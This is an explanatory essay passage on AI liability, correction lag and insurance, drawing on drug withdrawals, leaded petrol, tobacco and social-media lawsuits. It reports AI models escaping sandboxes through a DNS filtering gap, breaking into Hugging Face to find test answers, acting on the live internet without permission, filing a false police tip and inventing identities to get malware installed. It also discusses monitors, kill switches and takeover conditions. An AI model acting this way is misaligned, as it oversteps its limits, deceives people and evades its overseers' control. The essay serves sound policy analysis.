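Under the directive, bystanders can claim as well as customers, and a company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. The family in the household robot example would therefore have a good claim, and so might a European family in the Raines' position. The man who lost his place in a fitness class would not, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. Developers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI systems, because their faults often surprise their developers.

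### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

Official pressure sometimes discourages caution. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. A company with this label can lose business from defence contractors as well as from the Pentagon.

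Anthropic said that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. It believed the government was punishing it for saying so publicly. The government held that the military should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not decide what soldiers may do. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Someone could accept that elected officials should make such decisions and still think the designation a strange remedy, since the Pentagon could have bought from another developer.

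The courts have disagreed, partly because the government made the two designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

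Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of the $14 billion a year the company was earning in February. The designation threatened much more, and Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions in revenue in 2026. It kept its limits and continued to grow, helped by consumers who supported it. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts would probably have had to give in. The dispute shows that official sanctions can fall on cautious developers too, since Anthropic faced one after insisting on more restrictions than its customer wanted.

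### Developers out of reach

Courts and regulators can do little to a developer with no office, staff or assets in their territory. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone in Italy could still download and run one.

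The new European directive partly addresses this problem by letting victims claim against the product's importer or the developer's EU representative if the developer is based outside the EU. The directive doesn't help a victim whose attacker downloaded a free model from abroad, because it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. However, a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

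People who modify open models are even harder to reach, because they can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result under a false name. Withdrawing the original model also leaves other people's copies in circulation. This happened in 2024, when the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the main public library of open models. Offenders had used that image model to make sexual images of children.

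Officials can sometimes stop a service without knowing much about who runs it. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to undress people in photographs, some of whom he could not identify. By mid-2025 ten of the sites had closed or become inaccessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. The companies that supply a website's hosting, domain name and, usually, payment processing can cut it off, but a person who runs a modified model on a home computer doesn't need those services.

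Some developers are easy to identify but ignore fines. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs collected online without permission. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and says European law does not apply to it. It had not paid when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against its managers in Austria in October 2025. The Dutch regulator has also considered holding the managers personally liable, which could make it risky for them to travel to Europe.

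American courts had jurisdiction over Clearview, but the company had too little money to pay damages to everyone whose face it had collected. In 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that instead gave the victims a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million. They will get more if Clearview's business grows.

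## How long correction takes

The public learned about Clearview's face database in January 2020, and its American victims waited until 2025 for their settlement. The delay matters because the argument's fourth premise is that a developer bears the cost of harm before the harm becomes irreversible. A death is irreversible as soon as it happens, so for ordinary harms the premise depends on how many people a product hurts before somebody changes or withdraws it.

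The time from the first harm to that change is the correction lag. It has four steps:

1. Noticing: someone realises that people are getting hurt.
2. Attributing: someone connects the harm to a particular product.
3. Deciding: the developer, a court or a regulator concludes that the product has to change.
4. Enforcing: the change reaches the copies that people actually use.

The household robot's owner notices the harm and knows its source within a second or two. With Cruise, all four steps took 22 days, and for part of that time officials did not know that the taxi had dragged its victim. Correcting other products has taken decades, and the delays came at different steps.

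### Drugs withdrawn because of deaths

Medicine has the best measurements of how long correction takes. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identifies 95 prescription drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn since 1950, with deaths as a stated reason. It draws on the World Health Organization's lists, regulators' websites and the medical literature. The table covers the 81 drugs launched after 1950.

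| Time from first reported death to first withdrawal in any country | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 31 | 38% |
| In the second year | 12 | 15% |
| More than two years | 38 | 47% |

The newer the drug, the sooner after its launch someone reported a death, but the time from that report to withdrawal did not shorten in 60 years. This lack of improvement is more striking because the study included only drugs withdrawn by 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, and the absence of longer delays for recent drugs should have made the lag seem to shrink.

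Drugs that killed people at normal doses stayed on sale for an average of four years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years for drugs that killed through overdoses. One possible reason is that a manufacturer can blame an overdose on the patient, much as OpenAI blamed misuse in the Raine case.

In a later study of drugs withdrawn for any harmful reaction, fatal or not, the same researchers found a median of six years between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*). For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but a quarter took eight years or more. Drugs whose reactions were reported quickly did not leave the market any faster afterwards.

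One reason for the delay is weak evidence. For 83% of the drugs linked to deaths, the case for withdrawal rested on doctors' reports about individual patients. A patient who dies after taking a pill might have died anyway, and withdrawing the pill hurts everyone it was helping, so a regulator may reasonably try a stronger warning first. The 47% therefore doesn't measure negligence, and researchers still dispute whether some of these drugs should have been withdrawn. In other cases, people clearly died because regulators waited. After New Zealand withdrew the asthma drug fenoterol, the country's asthma death rate fell markedly.

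Enforcement also varied between countries. Only 26 of the 95 drugs disappeared from every country that had sold them, and 16 stayed on sale somewhere after at least two countries had withdrawn them. Doctors recorded the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, but Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999.

Both studies probably understate how long dangerous drugs stay in use. They measure from the first report, which may come well after the first injury, and they leave out drugs that have killed people and are still on sale. But they also leave out drugs that a new warning made safe enough to keep selling, and some of those corrections may have been quick.

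These delays occurred in the drug industry, which has far more supervision than AI. Companies need a licence to sell a drug, regulators can revoke it, and manufacturers in most rich countries must pass on reports of serious side effects. Doctors wrote 76% of the published reports of deaths. They examine their patients and know which drugs each one was taking, whereas victims of AI-enabled fraud have no such observer.

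### Leaded petrol and cigarettes

Two notorious cases took much longer than most drugs did.

| Step | Leaded petrol in the United States | Cigarettes in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1924: five refinery workers die | By the 1930s: doctors see lung cancer becoming more common |
| Attributing | 1924 for the workers, after 1965 for the public | 1950: large studies link smoking to lung cancer |
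| Deciding | 1973: the government orders a gradual reduction in lead | 1998: the main companies settle with 46 states |
| Enforcing | 1996: a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles takes effect | Cigarettes are still on sale |

Leaded petrol was nearly taken off the market for good soon after it went on sale in 1923. The following year, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey hallucinated and died. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and in 1925 its producer suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 people, many of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it wanted the research to continue. Sales resumed, and for about four decades the companies that profited from lead paid for most of that research.

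Progress stalled at attributing harm to the exhaust from leaded petrol. Everyone accepted that concentrated lead had killed the workers, but the harm from exhaust was small for each person and spread over the whole population, so there was no unexposed group to compare with. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels doctors regarded as normal were about a hundred times the natural ones. Health was only part of the reason for removing lead from petrol, because lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit. Once the lead came out, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 78% in little more than a decade. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

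It took much less time to attribute harm to cigarettes than to decide what to do about it. Smokers began suing in 1954, and for about 40 years the companies paid them nothing in damages. The companies disputed the science in public and told juries that smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to a smoker's widower, but an appeals court overturned the award. Customers responded to the evidence faster than the courts did, although addiction slowed them. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12% in 2022.

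People remember these cases because they went very badly, so the cases can't show how long correction usually takes. Some corrections are fast. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Investigators linked the deaths to the capsules within two days, and within about a week the manufacturer had recalled some 31 million bottles nationwide. The pattern was easy to see because the poison killed within hours and several of the victims lived near one another. Lung cancer is harder to trace to any one cause because it takes decades to appear and has several possible causes.

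### Social media

Social media is the closest precedent for chatbots, because its makers also release software to hundreds of millions of people without needing a licence. The plaintiff in the first trial, whom the court called Kaley, joined Instagram at nine, in about 2015. She was 20 when a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube had contributed to her mental-health problems. Her lawyers objected to design features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of the screen, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

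The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*. Meta made roughly $165 million a day in profit in 2025, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. At that rate, it made $4.2 million in about 37 minutes. The verdict mattered mostly because thousands of other people had brought similar claims.

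On June 9 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The companies had relied on the right to free speech and on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Mondaq reports that the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She also distinguished liability for design from liability for speech. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, so the case may continue for years. Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). If Meta is right, the correction was a mistake, and these dates show only how long it took to impose.

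State governments got changes to the product sooner than private plaintiffs did. The states began investigating in 2021 and sued in 2023, and Meta settled on August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the order gave Meta six months to make the changes, so a child who joined Instagram at nine, when the investigation began, will be about 15 by the deadline.

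The payment of up to $17 billion, spread over ten years, is more than a hundred days of Meta's 2025 profit. It is a far larger penalty than Kaley's award, and Meta faces others. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

The settlement's terms also depend on Meta's competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and its payments rise. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets this as a cushion in case the competitors refuse. A regulator who can bind only one company may have to accept a weaker correction, because teenagers who reach the limit on one app can switch to another.

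People inside Meta seem to have noticed the harm early. Michigan Public (2026) reports testimony that Meta's own studies found young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged publicly. The states also accused the head of Instagram of promoting a feature that reminded teenagers to take a break, although few of them used it. A little-used safety feature can delay correction by leading outsiders to believe that the company has already dealt with the problem.

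Settlements also slow the courts down, because they set no precedent that could speed up the next case, although they get plaintiffs paid sooner. After the verdict in Kaley's case, the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company. Meta settled with two more teenagers in late October (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Snap settled with the same two on November 2, which ended the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

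Suits against AI developers may avoid one cause of delay. According to Mondaq, Section 230 protects companies from liability for material that others supplied, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Developers can still invoke free speech, as Character.AI did, and appeals courts have not yet decided how far that defence goes. The suits over deaths linked to chatbots, which began in 2024, have so far followed the slow pattern.

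### What a delay costs while use is growing

The same delay in correcting a harmful feature does more damage when a product is spreading quickly. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. A harmful feature that took those two years to correct would have reached about eight times as many people each week at the end as at the beginning.

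If ChatGPT's use grew at a constant percentage rate over the two years, it would have had about 283 million weekly users after the first year. Weekly users would have averaged 176 million in the first year and 497 million in the second. If harm was proportional to use, about three quarters of it would fall in the second year. Cutting the lag from two years to one would prevent that share, compared with half for a product with constant sales.

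This overstates the harm from a flaw in a single model, because developers replace their models within months. It is more accurate for behavior that passes from one model to the next, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. It also leaves out that a larger audience can make a rare harm easier to notice. If a chatbot seriously misleads one user in ten million each week, there are 10 weekly cases among 100 million users and 80 among 800 million. Eighty may be enough for doctors or journalists to see a pattern.

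### How quickly AI developers notice and respond

Developers themselves have published most of the exact correction times available for AI. These times come from incidents in 2026 that all happened during training or testing.

| Incident | Until the developer noticed | After the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot (September 20) | 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |
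| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during security tests (from April) | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police (July 18) | 72 days | Anthropic ended the test, and told the police nine days later |

In the September incident, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. After the agent failed to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and three minutes after that, a human reviewer took over, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】AI接連發生失控事件，OpenAI再次暫停最先進模型訓練* (2026).

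OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1. It later said the pause began on September 20, the day of the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. On either date, the correction was fast and expensive, and no court had ordered it.

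OpenAI had paused some training once before, for two weeks that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The second reason concerned harm that had not happened yet, so in that respect OpenAI acted before there was any lag to measure, as advocates of deterrence hope developers will.

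After the summer pause, OpenAI set targets for its response times. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September the alert came promptly, but the decision was slow, as it had been with drugs, and the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule seems to allow.

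By November OpenAI had a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). The monitor can send the stop command itself, which could remove the human delay if OpenAI lets it act without human approval. If the system breaks down, models lose permission to produce output until it is working again. Stopping a model this way still depends on the monitor detecting a problem. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing.

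The models in Anthropic's security tests ran without the monitoring the company normally uses to prevent misuse. Evidence of the break-ins had been in its files since April, but nobody found it until staff began reading through the records on July 23. Anthropic says it halted the tests that day.

The false police tip came from a different automated exercise, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Late on July 18, the model sent a message through a police page about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police system marked the message as spam, so no investigator saw it.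 Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process and added another check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

The tip did almost no damage, but it shows how much outsiders can depend on a developer to trace a harm. It read like a message from an ordinary witness, so a detective who followed it up and found nothing would have had no reason to suspect an AI company. The police learned the truth only because Anthropic searched its records and told them. Outsiders sometimes find such things themselves. Condon reports that Transluce, an independent evaluator, spotted what appeared to be OpenAI agents trying to break into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed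 this.

These response times are probably close to the best that AI developers can do, because the models were running on the companies' own computers, the companies had complete records, and stopping a test costs much less than withdrawing a popular product and losing customers. After release, the evidence is scattered among millions of private conversations.

### Software that can change in hours

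The drug figures may not apply to AI, because software is much easier to correct than a pill. A manufacturer has to get a drug back from pharmacies and bathroom cabinets in dozens of countries, while an AI company can change a model on its own servers, and users get the new version the next time they log in. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o after the flattering update, faster than any drug company or carmaker could recall a product.

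The reply is right about enforcing, but being able to change a product in hours doesn't make a company want to, especially when the harmful feature also keeps users on the app. Instagram is software too, and Meta could have switched off autoplay for teenagers at any time since Kaley joined. Meta agreed to let them turn it off only after a verdict, a federal trial and a settlement. For harm of this kind, the lag depends on how long outsiders need to collect evidence and force a decision.

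Being able to change an AI system easily helps most when the developer already wants to fix the problem, as it usually will if its own customers are complaining. Frequent changes can also make it harder to establish that the system caused a harm. A drug's formula stays the same for years, so doctors in different countries can compare patients who took the same thing. A chatbot may change several times between a harmful conversation and the resulting lawsuit, and the victim's expert can't test the version that gave the answer unless the developer has kept it.

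Restoring an old version is also much quicker than building a better one. OpenAI could undo its update because the previous model was available and seemed acceptable. If every earlier version has the same flaw, the developer has to retrain the model or add filters, then test whether the repair has caused new problems. Until then, it must either leave the flawed model running or withdraw a service that people and businesses rely on, much the same choice a regulator faces with a useful but harmful drug.

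For models with published weights, even enforcing a correction is slow and may never be complete, because downloaded copies stay in circulation, as those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The developer can release a repaired version and warn everyone about the old one. A hospital or a bank will probably install the repair, but someone who uses the flaw to commit fraud will keep the old copy.

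## Harm too large to compensate or to learn from

Even the slowest corrections, such as the removal of lead from petrol, left companies that could change and people who could force them to. A large enough harm can destroy both. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would gain $4 billion from the precaution. But the developer can lose at most the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million. That is a tenth of what the precaution costs, so the developer does better by taking the risk.

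Raising the damages does not solve this judgment-proof problem, because the developer already can't pay them. Weil points out that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. A precaution that reduced the harm in the example from $500 billion to $50 billion would save society an expected $4.5 billion but would not reduce the amount the developer could expect to pay.

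A small effect, which Trout credits to the economist Randolph Beard, works in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, its owners would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions cost them slightly less than their price. But if the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, the discount is at most 1%.

In 2025, Trout thought a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt many AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have paid. Anthropic has since become much richer, and Zvi Mowshowitz reads its share filing as showing $131 billion on hand. If Anthropic stood to lose all of that, a 1% chance of ruin would be an expected loss of $1.31 billion, so the $1 billion precaution would be worth buying. It would still refuse a $2 billion precaution, although society would gain $3 billion from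 it.

Owners also lose future profits when a company fails. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value above $1 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out that value, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion for the owners, more than enough to justify either precaution. Victims could collect far less than $1 trillion, because most of that value is expected future profit, which the disaster would eliminate. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worst for small developers and for harms that exceed even the largest company's value. According to the host of the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, American regulators value a life at about $10 million. By that measure, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths.

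### Oil drillers in Texas

Many small oil and gas companies in Texas were also judgment-proof, though for smaller harms. They often ran only one well or a few, and a company that contaminated groundwater could avoid paying for the cleanup by declaring bankruptcy. In June 2001, Texas passed a law that made drillers insure against damage beyond their assets. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

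Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare drillers before and after the change. Small firms produced less, and their environmental record improved substantially. Their violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while those of large drillers did not meaningfully change. The insurance rule is a convincing explanation for this difference, because stricter inspections or a change in the oil price would probably have affected large drillers too. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused, so the rule gave them no new reason to be careful.

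Deterrence and selection both contributed, as some small drillers improved their practices and those with the worst records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The rest was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth. UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* quotes Boomhower as calling such rules "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries".

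So a market can replace careless firms with careful ones, as the argument for market discipline predicts, but in Texas this took a law. The law also had advantages that a similar rule for AI would lack. Drillers break water rules often enough for insurers to tell careful ones from careless ones, and commercial insurers can afford to cover a contaminated well. For AI, there is no record of past catastrophes from which to set a premium.

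### Damages for near misses

If a court cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe, it might make the developer pay for smaller accidents that could have become one. Hanson proposes a formula for this in *Foom Liability*:

D = (M + H) × F^N

*D* is the damages the developer owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. Legislators would choose both. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

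1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It had a wide scope of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the formula would work. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that kept them offline, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They stole login credentials and moved through the company's internal systems for most of four days, but did not touch customer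 data.

Suppose the cleanup cost Hugging Face $4 million and legislators had set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2. Conditions 2, 3 and 8 arguably contributed, so OpenAI would owe $5 million × 2³, or $40 million. If a jury also found that OpenAI had monitored the models negligently, the damages would double to $80 million. The table shows the damages with a higher multiplier.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages if *F* = 2 | Damages if *F* = 3 |
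|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $40 million | $135 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $405 million |
| 8 | $1.28 billion | $32.8 billion |

The fixed sum *M* makes the developer pay even if nobody suffers a measurable loss. With *F* at 2 and three conditions, a break-in that did no damage would still cost the developer $8 million. The multiplier has a much larger effect, but Hanson doesn't suggest a value for it. He hopes people who disagree about the danger could accept the formula and then argue about the two numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers a catastrophe far more likely than Hanson does, replied that he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

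The formula weights every condition equally, so stealing a password counts as much as a radical change in values. Developers now sell many agents that can do a wide range of tasks, and an ordinary accident with one of them could easily meet two conditions. That would multiply the damages by four or nine, even if the accident had little to do with a loss of control.

Weil would instead base the damages on an estimate of what could have happened. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a system that does limited harm but could have done far worse. The risk that it would kill a million people was 0.01%, and the risk that it would wipe out humanity was 0.0001%. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000, counting only the eight billion people now alive. At $10 million per life, the expected harm comes to $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second.

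Weil wants courts to spread such sums across the accidents for which victims can sue. If releasing the system had a one-in-ten chance of leading to such an accident, the damages would have to be ten times the expected harm, or $810 billion. No developer could pay that, so damages for a near miss can be as impossible to collect as damages for the catastrophe. Even without the risk of extinction, the damages would be $10 billion, about the most that Weil believes current insurance policies cover.

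Weil would have courts consider how much uninsurable risk the developer created and how far preventing this particular accident would also have reduced that risk. A chatbot that gets a recipe wrong would therefore lead to little in extra damages, while an agent that hides its actions from its owner might lead to a great deal. Each side would call experts. Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes, but he thinks the incentive would still be about right as long as they did not consistently set the damages too high or too low.

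But AI experts disagree far more than experts in most trials do. If the developer's expert put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, that part of the expected harm would fall from $80 billion to $80 million. Current American law is another obstacle, because it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Courts also usually limit punitive damages to nine times the victim's loss. If they applied that limit to the $4 million in the Hugging Face example, OpenAI would owe at most $40 million in total, however many of Hanson's conditions it met.

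Liability also leaves safety research underfunded, however large the damages, because it rewards a developer for reducing its own risk but not for discoveries that help its competitors reduce theirs. One supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability alone cannot solve this problem.

### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance makes a judgment-proof company pay for risk in advance. Suppose the law required the developer worth $10 billion to carry another $20 billion in insurance. A fair premium for a 1% risk would be $200 million. If the insurer could see that the $1 billion precaution worked, the developer would save that premium and its own expected loss of $100 million, a total of $300 million. The precaution would still cost more than it saved unless the required cover rose to at least $90 billion.

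Insurers don't sell that much cover. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators reach the low billions, and some companies combine several. Cover for AI is much smaller, as these amounts from Trout and CSIS show.

| Cover, claim or risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest limits on specialist AI policies | $25–50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million |
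| Anthropic's copyright settlement, paid from its own funds | $1.5 billion |
| Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover | About $20 billion |
| The harm in the example | $500 billion |

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can charge less to customers who are careful, inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss or refuse to cover them. American car insurers also founded a research institute in 1959 whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

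Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent them and managers tend to underestimate them. To his surprise, he concluded that the main problem in frontier AI was not judgment-proofness, meaning that companies can't pay all the damages they would owe. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He worries more about the race for customers, overconfident founders and the lack of money for safety research.

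For this reason Trout wants developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one that they own together. Such an insurer could pay for safety research and benefit from it whichever developer used the results. He would not let developers satisfy the rule with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which leave the risk with the same owners. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, might gain from such a rule, though he says it did not fund his research.

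In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer. They recall that in 2012 the US government hoped insurers would reduce hacking by learning from claims which defences worked and giving discounts to companies that used them. Instead, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, because they could not easily tell how secure its computers were. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not how well. A company that improved its security usually paid the same premium as before.

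Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers hesitated to ask for thorough inspections because customers might go to a competitor. Trout's single insurer would have no competitors, but it would still lack data on AI catastrophes and proof of which safeguards prevent them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent. For other AI systems, they prefer mandatory reporting and testing. They therefore approve of California's focus on transparency, although the law's $1 million limit applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people.

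Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general business policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

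These filings allow insurers to exclude AI from coverage, but insurers may choose not to. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that companies are adopting AI quickly but that insurance for it is patchy.

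Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down on the same day, but a fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of insured businesses at once. There was already little insurance for catastrophes. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

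An insurance exclusion may make a business more careful about the AI it uses, since the business will bear the loss. But then no insurer inspects the system or charges less for a safer one. CSIS therefore describes the industry as regulating "by withdrawal".

The US government has filled such gaps before, supporting insurance for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI. This would help victims get paid, but a developer that expects the government to pay has less incentive to prevent a disaster. Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers for the cover according to their risk, which would restore some of that incentive if the government could estimate the risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power. CSIS replies that a reactor accident happens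 in one known place, whereas a faulty model can cause losses across the economy.

### Whether near misses come first

Near-miss damages are no use if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Hanson thinks this is unlikely because a sudden takeover by an AI system would require a long series of coincidences. While improving itself, the system would have to find a secret, enormous innovation that was useful for a wide range of tasks and kept producing rapid gains. It would also have to become an agent and its values would have to change radically, and its owners would have to fail to notice or act before they lost the ability to stop it. If one step goes differently, the result may be a near miss, such as a system that escapes but is not capable enough to do lasting damage.

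Suppose there are ten near misses for each catastrophe, in random order. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is one in eleven, or about 9%. But a near miss is a warning only if people notice it. If they notice one in five, there are two visible warnings for each catastrophe, and the chance that the catastrophe comes before both is one in three. That chance could rise further as AI improves, because a system that is better at hiding its actions will produce fewer visible failures.

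Events in the summer of 2026 gave Hanson's prediction some support. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company in a similar test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety tests. One model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that contained malware. According to CSIS, none of that summer's escapes caused substantial harm.

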